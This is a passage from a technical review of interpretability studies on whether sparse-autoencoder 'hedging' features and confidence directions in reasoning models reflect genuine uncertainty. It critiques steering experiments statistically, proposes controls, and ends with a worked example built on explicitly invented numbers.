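| 25953 (exploration) | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 12.8 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14.7 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
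| 46691 (reflection) | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |

Feature 61104 has the largest gain on AIME, but the exam has only 30 problems, so the gain is from 16 correct answers to 20. Treating the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

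$$\sqrt{\frac{0.533 \times 0.467}{30} + \frac{0.667 \times 0.333}{30}} \approx 0.125$$

The gain of 13.3 points is only slightly larger than its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −11 to 38 points. A paired test is more sensitive because both scores come from the same problems. But even in the most favorable case, where only four outcomes changed, all from wrong to right, the two-sided p-value would be 0.125.

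It is also the best result of several. If steering had no real effect and chance alone changed six outcomes in each run, a given feature would gain four or more problems 11% of the time, and at least one of ten independent features would do so 69% of the time. The 69% figure is somewhat too high because all the features share one unsteered baseline. That baseline may have scored slightly low by chance, since every steered run in the table scored higher on AIME, even the one for feature 3942.

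The MATH-500 gains have a different problem, because the same benchmark was used to select the features. If 25 of the 500 outcomes changed at random in each run, about 16 of 46 features with no effect would appear to gain at least half a point, but only nine of the 46 tested gained that much. AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, were not used in the selection. Amplifying feature 61104 produced ten more correct answers across their combined 228 questions. This is distinguishable from chance only if fewer than about 26 outcomes changed, so a real benefit is possible but far from established.

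A real benefit wouldn't show that the feature represents doubt either. *ChainSearch* (2026) notes that steering a behavior such as reflection can raise accuracy indirectly, although the direction encodes the behavior and not correctness.

Amplifying feature 61104 shortened the model's traces by 3% on AIME, 8% on MATH-500 and 5% on GPQA. This fits the "uncertainty" label poorly, because a less sure model would probably check more and write more. Amplifying five other features, including the two that Galichin and colleagues associate with reflection, lengthened traces on all three benchmarks.

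The paper's introduction pairs accuracy gains with length increases that come from different features. For AIME, it reports a 13.4% accuracy gain and 18.5% longer traces, but the gain comes from amplifying feature 61104 and the length increase from amplifying feature 4395. For MATH-500, it reports a 2.2% gain and 20.5% longer traces, but the gain comes from feature 4395, which lengthened traces by only 5%, and the length increase comes from feature 16778.

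Shorter traces aren't conclusive evidence against the label, though. The differences for 61104 are small and have no error bars, and length is an imperfect measure of checking. *Routes of Reasoning* (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Suppressing the experts associated with reflection made traces 5% longer, while suppressing those associated with planning made them 22% shorter. Feature 61104 could in principle increase doubt and still shorten traces for some other reason. Counting how often the steered model goes back over a step would be more informative.

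### A less successful attempt

Ma and colleagues used the same formula and the same strength of 2 on Gemma-3-12B, with the three features that best separated mathematical reasoning from ordinary text. None of them helped:

| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes these as "minimal changes", which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 37.9% to 13.6%. Guessing on four-option questions would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer when steered with feature 1053. The steering seems to have damaged the model's output in general, so the drop is very weak evidence about what the feature represents.

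The two experiments may have produced different results because they used different kinds of model. Gemma-3-12B is an ordinary instruction-tuned model that wrote out its reasoning because it was prompted to, whereas Galichin and colleagues steered a model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces. A direction that prolongs reasoning might help only a model trained to use the extra length.

The results also depend on how the features were chosen. Galichin and colleagues reported features that had already done well when amplified, while Ma and colleagues chose theirs by activation alone. Only nine of Galichin and colleagues' 46 features improved accuracy in the first round, so three picked at random from the 46 would include none of the nine about half the time.

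The two strengths of 2 aren't really equal either, because the size of the edit also depends on the feature's maximum activation, which varies widely between features and models. Suppose the residual stream vector has a length of 100 and each feature's direction has a length of 1. Steering at a strength of 2 then adds a vector 20% as long as the original if the maximum activation is 10, and 120% as long if it is 60. Galichin and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 8 on ten of their features and found that 1 to 3 worked best for their model. Ma and colleagues tested only 2, which may have been too strong for Gemma.

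Troitskii and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by scaling the added vector to the length of the residual stream vector. Their strength of 1.5 therefore adds a vector one and a half times as long as the original. Steering the whole response at that strength degraded its quality, so they steered only the first 100 tokens.

Ma and colleagues regard steering as a supplementary check and not a reliable indicator of whether a feature encodes reasoning. Their caution applies to both experiments, because accuracy can rise when a feature promotes useful words and can fall when a representation of real uncertainty is pushed far outside its normal range.

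### When suppression breaks the output

*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (August 2026) suppresses features and then counts uncertainty words. Cheng, Lu and colleagues chose the three features with the highest total activation on easy problems in a 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model. They multiplied each feature's activation by $1 - \alpha$ as the model wrote its trace, with $\alpha$ set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 1, where 1 is full suppression. The table gives one result per feature, with densities shown as changes per 1,000 tokens.

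| Measure | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty words, such as "might" and "maybe" | +9.25 | −4.16 | −0.99 |
| Metacognitive phrases, such as "wait" and "let me" | +34.17 | −19.38 | −4.33 |
| LaTeX expressions | −40.28 | −35.22 | −29.54 |
| Responses that still box the final answer | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Output length | +454% | +410% | +107% |

Feature 4416 looks most like a hedging feature. Its strongest activations include "Maybe this approach isn't working", and suppressing it made uncertainty words rarer. But suppression also made the output five times as long, removed most of its LaTeX and left almost no outputs ending in a boxed answer. Because so much else changed, the drop in uncertainty words alone doesn't show that the feature produces doubt.

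Word density can be a misleading measure of uncertainty. Suppressing feature 28634 increased the density of uncertainty words, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the feature normally reduces uncertainty. Informal working usually contains more hedges and less LaTeX than a final write-up, so a response that stops before the write-up will have a higher density of hedges even if the model is no less certain than before.

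The study interprets the longer outputs as repetitive because the ratio of distinct words to total words fell by 63% for this feature. But that ratio falls as almost any text gets longer. If the output became 5.5 times as long without using any new words, the ratio would fall by 82%. The missing boxed answers are better evidence that something went wrong.

Such disruption is likely because the chosen features have the highest total activation. They contribute a lot to the residual stream, and removing any large contribution might damage formatting. Suppressing other features with similar total activation would have shown whether the effect was specific to these three.

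### When a significant effect has the wrong explanation

Even an effect that clearly exceeds a random control can be misleading. In the 2026 workshop paper *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino studied features that distinguish known from unknown entities in a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model. The best single feature had an AUROC of 0.814. If such features controlled calibration, changing them should help the model answer when it has the relevant knowledge and decline when it doesn't.

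Steering with the single best feature had no effect on when the model declined to answer. Suppressing 200 features at once had an effect four to eight standard deviations larger than suppressing random sets of 200, but it also made the model invent more answers. A language model grader found that, for entities the tested model was supposed to know, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct answers fell from 8% to zero.

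A drop in hedging is also easy to misread. If suppressing a feature makes a model write "I'm not sure" less often, its confidence may now better match its knowledge, or it may just have stopped expressing uncertainty when it doesn't know the answer. Only the accuracy of its answers can distinguish the two. Patel and colleagues' suppression of mixed features raises the same concern, because the model's entropy fell much more than its errors did.

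Random sets of features can also be too weak a control. In an SAE with 65,536 features, of which about 85 are active per token, a random set of 200 contains an average of 0.26 active features, so suppressing it usually changes nothing. Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose their random features from those active on the test questions, which is a fairer comparison.

### Controls for a hedging feature

A large enough push in almost any direction can disrupt a model, and a disrupted model may hedge more, as it did when Ward and colleagues added random noise. Every steering experiment therefore needs random directions of the same size, added at the same layer and tokens. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) uses 5 to 20 of them and calculates a p-value from the number $k$, out of $N$, that match or exceed the effect of the tested direction:

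$$p = \frac{k+1}{N+1}$$

With five random directions as controls, the smallest possible p-value is 0.17, and with 20 it is 0.048. Reaching 0.01 requires at least 99. Directions of other active features make a useful second control, since a random direction may be one that has little effect on the model.

Researchers should also test both adding and subtracting the feature's direction at several strengths. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) reports that adding a vector for "uncertainty estimation" made that behavior more common in distilled R1 models, and subtracting it made the behavior less common. This is better evidence than an effect from only adding or only subtracting, although the measured behavior was again in the model's written output. Subtracting a direction also differs from suppressing the feature, because it can push activations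 past the point where the feature is inactive and into states the feature never produces.

Testing a feature at only one steering strength can give the wrong sign for its effect. Troitskii and colleagues tried five strengths in each direction. Amplifying the features that promote "wait" should have made the first "wait" come sooner, but on average it came slightly later, which they attribute to steering too strongly.

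Finding no effect at any strength is informative only if the edits were large enough to matter. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) tested nine strengths, from −3 to 3, of a direction that predicts problem difficulty. Trace length changed by no more than 5%, as it did with random directions. This suggests that the model doesn't use the difficulty direction to decide how long to reason, but it could also mean that all the edits were too small. Also testing a direction known to change behavior, such as one that promotes "wait", would help rule that out.

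The most important control for hedging is to block the hedging words while steering. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) blocks words by taking 17 keywords, finding every token in the vocabulary that contains one, and making those tokens almost impossible to generate. A researcher should check the expanded list by hand, because "know" contains "now" and "many" contains "any". Models also produce substitutes, such as "hold on", so the list may need several rounds of additions.

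If steering still causes more rechecking when words like "wait" are blocked, those words can't fully explain the effect. A researcher can also raise the probability of "wait" directly, without changing the residual stream, until the word is as common as it was under steering. If the model then rechecks just as often, promoting the word is enough to explain the effect of steering.

Researchers can also test the feature without letting the model continue its reasoning. They stop a trace at a point where the model's answers vary, change the feature's activation at the existing tokens, and have the model answer immediately. Any change in the answer distribution must come from the edit, because the reasoning text is the same.

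| Test | Feature that only promotes hedging words | Feature the model uses as a signal of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify with hedging words blocked | Little or no extra rechecking | More rechecking |
| Make the words equally common without steering | As much rechecking as with steering | Less rechecking than with steering |
| Amplify, then have the model answer immediately | Same spread of answers | Wider spread or lower stated confidence |
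| Suppress, then have the model answer immediately | Same spread of answers | Narrower spread or higher stated confidence |

A recheck should count only if the model recomputes or rereads something, whatever words introduce it. The researcher should report accuracy separately from the share of responses with a usable answer, so that a breakdown like the one in Gemma isn't mistaken for a change in reasoning or confidence. Thirty problems are too few for any of these measurements. If steering switches a fifth of the answers between right and wrong, in either direction, detecting a net gain of five percentage points with 80% power takes about 630 problems.

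## Comparing the feature with other measures of internal confidence

Researchers can also look for a model's uncertainty without starting from hedging words or SAE features. For example, they can ask the model how confident it is and find the activations that determine its reply. Such experiments have found confidence signals that affect what models do. A hedging feature that represents uncertainty should be related to these signals, while a feature that only makes "wait" more likely need not be, even if it changes some of the same behavior.

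### Confidence stored after an answer

When a model rates its confidence in an answer it has already written, it might work out the rating only when asked, or it might retrieve an assessment it made earlier. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities, mainly with Gemma 3 27B and short factual questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a newline, and a request for a rating that ended in a colon. A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the activation at the newline couldn't depend on the request.

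The model nevertheless used information from the newline for its rating. Steering the newline's activation along a direction that separates high from low confidence changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and steering one token after the newline had no effect. Copying the newline's activation from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the second question's rating, and copying in the opposite direction raised the low-confidence question's rating. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had no such effect, so the activation carried more than the content of the answer.

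The model seems to assess its answer right after writing it, store the result, and retrieve it when asked for a rating. With a shortened prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the newline changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did.

A check with GPT-4o-mini found no hedging words in the answers, so this signal doesn't come from them. The signal also contains information beyond the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in verbal confidence, while the activation at the newline explained 38%.

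Most of these experiments suppressed reasoning, so they provide limited evidence about hedging features in traces. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model, and again found confidence information at the newline. But replacing that activation with an average no longer had a clear effect, because many tokens in the trace held similar information. Suppressing a hedging feature might likewise leave verbal confidence unchanged even if the feature represents uncertainty. Correlation isn't enough to show that a feature affects verbal confidence, since probes could read confidence from positions where steering had no effect.

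### Confidence and the decision to abstain

If models use their confidence, it should affect more than the ratings they give. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied whether it affects abstention. Four models were given 1,000 factual questions with four answer choices each, first without the option to abstain and then with it. The main results come from GPT-4o, which abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round, calculated from its answer probabilities, predicted when it would abstain in the second. A 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and at 77% confidence, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

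Confidence was by far the best predictor tested, with a standardized effect about ten times that of question difficulty. It still left most of the variation unexplained, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 would be perfect prediction. Adding verbal confidence improved the predictions in all four models, although it was worse than the answer probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

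The researchers then steered Gemma 3 27B with a confidence direction. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered most strongly toward high confidence. They attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers.

The evidence from Kumaran and colleagues' direction is weaker than it seems, because they built the direction by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with questions where it preferred it only slightly. This comparison builds the tendency to abstain into the direction. The model also picks whichever option is most probable, so moving probability away from the abstention option is almost the same as abstaining less and can hardly explain it. A direction built from verbal confidence, in prompts that don't mention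 abstaining, would be a better test.

They also decoded both kinds of confidence from the activation just before the answer and concluded that each reflects only part of a richer internal representation. So a hedging feature that correlates weakly with one measure could still track another part of the model's uncertainty.

### A direction from verbal confidence

The closest evidence to hedging features comes from *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026), which studied long reasoning traces from three 32-billion-parameter models. It focused on answer proposals, which are sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop, such as "Therefore, I think the answer is X" but not "Maybe the answer is X." The average trace contained about eight proposals, but 87% of traces proposed only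 one distinct answer, so the models often went back over an answer without changing it.

After each proposal, the researchers added an unfinished sentence in which the model had to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They calculated the expected rating from the probabilities of the digits. If the model gave 8 and 6 equal probability, for example, its verbal confidence would be 7. They split the proposals at the median rating, took 100 from each half, and subtracted the average activations:

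$$v_{conf} = \frac{1}{|M^+|}\sum_{p \in M^+} h(p) - \frac{1}{|M^-|}\sum_{q \in M^-} h(q)$$

The difference-in-means direction is the average of $h$ over the high-confidence proposals $M^+$ minus its average over the low-confidence proposals $M^-$, where $h$ is the residual stream vector at the last token of the added sentence. If the two averages were (2, 1) and (0.5, 1), the direction would be (1.5, 0). Within each model, the directions from five benchmarks had cosine similarities of at least 0.85. Asking for a rating from 1 to 100, or for "low", "medium" or "high", produced directions that worked about as well, so the direction isn't tied to particular digits.

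Cheng and colleagues compared the confidence direction with two others. The commitment direction separates the last proposal in a trace from earlier ones. The backtracking-word direction separates proposals by how likely the next token is to be a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm". They added each direction at a single token, once with a positive sign and once with a negative one, usually scaled to the average length of the residual stream vector. The table shows the difference between the two results, using the dataset and layer that worked best for each outcome.

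| Model | Direction | Probability of a backtracking word (percentage points) | Verbal confidence (0–9 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | 58.5 | 4.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | 55.6 | 1.1 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Backtracking word | 78.6 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Confidence | 64.5 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Commitment | 64.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | Backtracking word | 95.4 | 0.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Confidence | 74.4 | 6.1 |
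| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Commitment | 81.4 | 0.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Backtracking word | 94.5 | 1.1 |

All three directions strongly changed the probability of backtracking, but only the confidence direction changed verbal confidence by much. Many ratings were already close to 9, which left little room to increase them, but even among proposals with low ratings, the commitment direction moved verbal confidence by less than one point on average.

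Models tend to be more confident later in a trace, so the confidence direction could have been tracking position. To check this, the researchers balanced the positions of the high- and low-confidence proposals, which removed 83% of the difference in position and kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. They don't report results for a random direction of the same size, but general disruption wouldn't explain why reversing the direction's sign makes a model backtrack less.

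The effects lasted when the researchers steered continuously at lower strengths, starting from a proposal in the middle of a trace. Averaged over the three models, steering toward confidence shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens and removed 4.2 proposals. Steering away from confidence added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposals. Accuracy changed by little more than one percentage point at most. But the usable range of strengths was narrow. When steering Qwen away from confidence, raising the strength from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered accuracy by 41 points.

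Steering toward confidence from the start of the response, when the locations of the proposals are still unknown, also shortened responses by 8% to 20% on average, but it lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Waiting 5,000 tokens before steering eliminated most of the accuracy loss, along with about half or more of the reduction in length.

### Confident words and confident states

Cheng and colleagues also changed the text without steering. Replacing a model's final proposal with a hedged version, such as "Perhaps the answer is X", raised the probability of a backtracking word by 30 to 33 percentage points. Steering away from confidence at half strength raised it by 23 to 31 points. Hedging in the text can therefore cause backtracking even when the model had been about to stop.

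Reducing backtracking was harder to achieve with words. At earlier proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word, confident replacements changed the probability of such a word by −6 to +1 percentage points, while steering toward confidence at half strength lowered it by 27 to 46 points. Adding a confident sentence after the proposal worked better, and made the models finish soon afterwards more often than steering did. But a neutral sentence, "So the answer is X", had much of the same effect, which suggests that repeating the answer mattered as well as sounding confident.

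The researchers also measured how far unsteered activations at each proposal pointed along that direction. In Olmo and Qwen, this measure had rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64 with whether the model then committed to its answer. In the distilled R1 model, that correlation was zero, although the measure correlated with the probability of a backtracking word in all three models. The zero correlation matters for feature 61104 because its model was also distilled from R1. Confidence may have less influence on when distilled models stop than on when models trained further with reinforcement learning do. Models also sometimes stop for reasons other than confidence. In some traces, the model remarks on how long it has spent and settles for an answer without sounding confident.

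### What the asymmetry suggests about "wait" features

The confidence direction changes backtracking, but the directions built from backtracking or commitment barely change verbal confidence. A simple explanation is that confidence is one of several inputs to the decision to backtrack, so changing the decision directly doesn't change confidence.

Troitskii and colleagues chose features by how much they raise the probability of "wait", which is close to how Cheng and colleagues built their backtracking-word direction. That direction had the largest effect on backtracking in every model but little effect on verbal confidence. A feature selected this way could therefore control when the model outputs "wait" and contain almost no information about its confidence. Features selected by their activity near hedging words, as feature 61104 was, might be different, because the model's confidence could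 be part of what activates them. Cheng and colleagues didn't test SAE features, so this is an inference from their directions.

The asymmetry may also depend partly on where they steered, because they tried to change verbal confidence by adding each direction at the end of the confidence question. If models store their assessment right after the answer, as Kumaran and colleagues found, the commitment direction might have more influence there. A fairer test would add it at the answer proposal and then ask for a rating. If the rating still barely changed, the case that backtracking and confidence are separate would be much stronger.

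### Directions built from doubt and certainty words

*U-Space* takes the opposite approach and builds uncertainty directions entirely from vocabulary. It uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how an intermediate activation affects the words a model will later produce. Where the logit lens skips the remaining layers, the Jacobian lens replaces them with their average linear effect:

$$\bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad g_{\ell,a} = \bar{J}_\ell^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,w_a$$

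The matrix $\bar{J}_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ changes the final layer $L$ at that token and later ones, averaged over ordinary text. The output vector for word $a$ is $w_a$, and $\gamma$ contains the scaling factors of the final normalization. The result, $g_{\ell,a}$, is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the score of word $a$.

In the toy example from the introduction to SAEs, the output vector for "maybe" was (0.5, 0.1), so one unit along the first axis added 0.5 to the word's score. Suppose the later layers turn a unit along the first axis into (1, 2) and leave the second axis unchanged. Ignoring normalization, the Jacobian lens then gives the direction (0.7, 0.1) for "maybe". One unit along the first axis adds 0.7 to the score instead of 0.5, because the later layers also add two units along the second axis, each worth 0.1.

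The uncertainty subspace is then built in four steps:

1. Take 61 words that mark uncertainty and 348 that express certainty from published lists.
2. Use a language model that measures similarity of meaning to sort both lists into four categories, which are ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.
3. In each category, average the directions of the doubt words and subtract the average for the certainty words.
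4. Adjust the four resulting directions so that they are at right angles.

The subtraction should remove whatever the two kinds of words have in common. To score a trace, the method takes the activation at the marker that ends the model's thinking and measures how far it points along each of the four directions. It rescales the vector of these four numbers to length 2 and applies a smooth version of ReLU. The score is the length of the result. A state pointing equally toward doubt in all four categories scores 2.63, and one pointing equally toward certainty in all four scores 0.63.

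Because of the rescaling, a state with only a small component in the subspace can score as high as one that lies mostly within it. The score therefore measures whether the state leans toward doubt or certainty, not how strongly.

### Length-controlled results

*U-Space* controls for trace length by sorting each model's traces on each benchmark into ten groups of similar length, calculating the AUROC within each group and averaging the results. Trace length had an AUROC of 0.686 for predicting wrong answers before this adjustment and 0.524 after it. The table shows length-controlled AUROCs, averaged over four benchmarks.

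| Score | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.521 | 0.527 | 0.523 |
| Number of different doubt words in the trace | 0.521 | 0.544 | 0.586 |
| Average next-token entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Subspace score | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| Subspace score times entropy | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

The subspace score did about as well as entropy, and the product of the two did better than either alone in all three models, so the subspace must contain some information about errors that entropy lacks. The score also did better than counting the same words in the text, which shows that the subspace does more than detect those words.

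The combined score worked equally well on the 77% of Gemma traces that contain none of the doubt words. However, those traces could still contain a lot of ordinary hedging, because the published examples from the list are words like "dubious" and "contradictory", not "wait" or "maybe". All of these results concern correctness, so they don't show that the score is low when the model is confidently wrong.

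The steering evidence consists of example outputs from Qwen3.5. Adding one of the four directions while the model read a question, or during 50 tokens of its reasoning, made it hesitate over simple problems. But the method constructs these directions to make doubt words more likely, so the hesitant text doesn't show that the model's assessment of its answer changed.

### Do vocabulary and uncertainty share directions?

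The success of the subspace suggests that doubt words and the model's uncertainty overlap in the residual stream. *U-Space* supports this with a reverse test that used pairs of prompts with no doubt words, where one prompt leaves something unresolved and the other doesn't. In one pair, two equally reliable documents give an account's opening balance. They give 4,200 and 3,900 pounds in the unresolved prompt, and both give 4,200 pounds in the other. For each category of uncertainty, *U-Space* took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of prompt across twelve pairs, then used the Jacobian lens to find the words closest to that difference. The closest words were "controversial" and "contentious" for conflicting evidence, "ambiguous" for ambiguity, and words for "cannot" in several languages for incompleteness.

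The overlap is small, however. The best-matching words had cosine similarities of 0.09 to 0.12 with these directions, compared with about 0.06 for the best match to a random direction. A word with a similarity of 0.12 accounts for only about 1.5% of the direction's squared length, though a group of related words could account for more. Decoding individual states put a doubt word among the 15 highest-scoring words in at most 0.1% of traces, even though the subspace score worked on the same states. For the same reason, someone labeling a feature from its top promoted words could miss a connection to uncertainty.

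Some of the overlap probably reflects doubt described in the text, or strange content, rather than the model's own uncertainty. One prompt for general uncertainty says a tag lists a kitten's weight as 9 kilograms and asks how much the kitten weighs. The closest words include "dubious" and "suspicious", which suit the odd claim, but the model could be quite sure of its answer. In another example, Qwen3.5 states that Shakespeare never specifies whether Hamlet was left-handed. The activations there point toward incompleteness, although the model may have no doubt that the play leaves the matter open.

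The results therefore suggest that states preceding wrong answers lean somewhat toward words that express doubt, even when the text contains none of the listed words. This makes it plausible that one feature responds to both hedging words and uncertainty, but it doesn't show that features which promote hedging words usually respond to both.

### Comparing directions

A researcher can compare a hedging feature with a confidence direction from the same model and layer by calculating their cosine similarity. If the feature represents uncertainty, its encoder weights and decoder direction should both point away from high confidence, giving negative similarities. Comparing these with the similarities for every other feature in the SAE shows whether they are unusual. Comparing the decoder direction with the Jacobian-lens directions for "wait" and "maybe" is also useful, because a close match would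 suggest that the feature predicts words through its effect on later layers.

Even if the feature's direction has low similarity to another confidence measure's direction, the two could still have similar effects later in the network. In Cheng and colleagues' models, the confidence and commitment directions had an average similarity of only 0.028 around the layer where steering worked best, yet both controlled backtracking.

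### Added predictive value

Another comparison is whether the feature improves predictions of the model's uncertainty. The researcher measures answer entropy at many points in many traces, fits a regression with a set of baseline predictors, and then adds the feature's activation:

$$\Delta R^2 = R^2_{\text{baseline + feature}} - R^2_{\text{baseline}}$$

The choice of baseline matters. A feature that represents uncertainty should improve on hedging words and trace length. It needn't improve on the confidence direction, because both could be reading the same internal signal. The numbers below are invented for two imaginary features:

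| Predictors of answer entropy | R² with feature A | R² with feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words and length | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| The same, plus the feature | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Hedging words, length and confidence direction | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The same, plus the feature | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Feature A adds almost no information beyond what is in the words. Feature B does contain information about uncertainty, but nearly all of it is also in the confidence direction. Testing only against the full baseline would have made both features look useless.

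The regression should be tested on traces that weren't used to fit it. All points from one trace should go in either the fitting set or the test set, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, because neighboring points are too similar to count as independent tests.

### Transfer of steering

The asymmetry between confidence and backtracking also suggests a test for individual features. The researcher adds the feature's direction where the model proposes an answer, records the probability of a backtracking word, then asks for a confidence rating before the model writes anything else. If backtracking becomes much more likely but the rating stays the same, the feature resembles the backtracking-word direction. If the rating also falls, the feature probably affects the model's assessment of its answer. The result should hold for ratings in words as well as numbers, since the feature might simply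 make low digits more likely.

Researchers can test the connection in reverse by steering with the confidence direction and recording the feature's activation. If the feature represents uncertainty, it should become less active when they add the direction and more active when they subtract it, on the same text. They have to steer at a layer before the feature's, because at the same layer the change in activation would follow directly from the encoder's weights and wouldn't show how the model computes its uncertainty.

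## A worked example: judging two hedging features

This example compares two imaginary hedging features, A and B, from the same SAE. Both have top examples full of "maybe" and "wait", and a language model has labeled both "uncertainty". The features are unrelated to the imaginary ones in earlier tables, and all their results below are invented. The test varies the wording of a trace and the reasoning model's uncertainty separately, which gives four cells.

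"Hedged" and "plain" describe the wording. "Sure" and "unsure" depend on 20 repeated answers to each problem. The model is sure if all 20 are the same, and unsure if the most common answer appears at most 12 times. The researcher discards the problems in between. These are the mean activations:

| Wording and state | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged, unsure | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Hedged, sure | 3.7 | 1.1 |
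| Plain, unsure | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Plain, sure | 0.3 | 0.7 |

### The arithmetic

The effect of wording is the difference between hedged and plain, averaged over the two states. The effect of uncertainty is the difference between unsure and sure, averaged over the two wordings. With H and P for hedged and plain, and U and S for unsure and sure:

$$\text{wording} = \frac{(m_{HU}-m_{PU})+(m_{HS}-m_{PS})}{2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{(m_{HU}-m_{HS})+(m_{PU}-m_{PS})}{2}$$

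For feature A, the average effect of wording is (3.5 + 3.4)/2 = 3.45 and that of uncertainty is (0.3 + 0.2)/2 = 0.25. For feature B, the average effect of wording is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4 and that of uncertainty is (1.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1.5. Wording has nearly 14 times as much effect as uncertainty on A, while uncertainty has almost four times as much effect as wording on B. These ratios are safer to compare across features than the raw effects, because one feature's activations can be larger than another's for reasons unrelated to wording or uncertainty.

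Suppose there are 60 unsure and 60 sure problems, and each feature's activation varies between problems with a standard deviation of 1. The standard error of the uncertainty effect is then

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{60}+\tfrac{1}{60}} \approx 0.18$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.61 for feature A and from 1.14 to 1.86 for feature B. Feature A might respond slightly to uncertainty, but even at the top of its interval, wording would affect it more than five times as much.

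Averages can hide a strong interaction, where the effect of uncertainty depends on the wording. Imagine a feature C with means of 3.2 (hedged, unsure), 0.6 (hedged, sure), 0.4 (plain, unsure) and 0.2 (plain, sure). Wording contributes 1.6 and uncertainty 1.4, so C looks like an even mixture. But a feature with means of 3.2, 1.8, 1.6 and 0.2 would have exactly the same two averages. The interaction tells them apart:

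$$\text{interaction} = (m_{HU}-m_{HS})-(m_{PU}-m_{PS})$$

This is 2.4 for C and zero for the other feature. C is strongly active only when the model both hedges and is unsure. The interaction is 0.1 for A and zero for B.

### Matching the problems

The sure and unsure problems need to match in difficulty. *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) splits a single dataset by entropy and attributes any difference to the model's uncertainty. This removes differences between datasets, but the uncertain questions are probably still harder. A researcher should measure difficulty separately, such as by the share of students or other models that solve each problem, and pair sure and unsure problems with similar values.

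The prompts also need to match in length and answer. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compare prompts only within groups that share a task, an answer and a length in tokens. When they pooled the groups, differences between groups typically accounted for most of the association between a feature and the output.

Sometimes a single sentence can change the model's uncertainty. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) uses pairs of stories about, for example, a pencil in a red, white or blue box. One version rules out two boxes and the other rules out only one, and both ask whether the pencil is in the blue box. The two versions match closely, but the researcher still has to sample answers, because Qwen3-4B committed to an answer in 27% of the undetermined stories even though the prompt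 told it to say "I don't know". A model that says "I don't know" all 20 times also belongs in the sure cells, because it has no doubt about what to answer.

### Editing the traces

Some traces already fall into the two less common cells, hedged but sure and plain but unsure. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that expressed doubt and the spread of sampled answers correlated at only 0.05 to 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the dataset. That study used short answers, but mismatches also occur in reasoning traces. Editing a trace lets us compare hedged and plain wording on the same problem.

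The simplest edit changes one word. The researcher looks for places in the model's own traces where "Maybe" and "So" each had at least a 5% chance of coming next, and makes one version with each word. The two versions, such as "Maybe it's 12" and "So it's 12", follow the same text, and the model could have written either.

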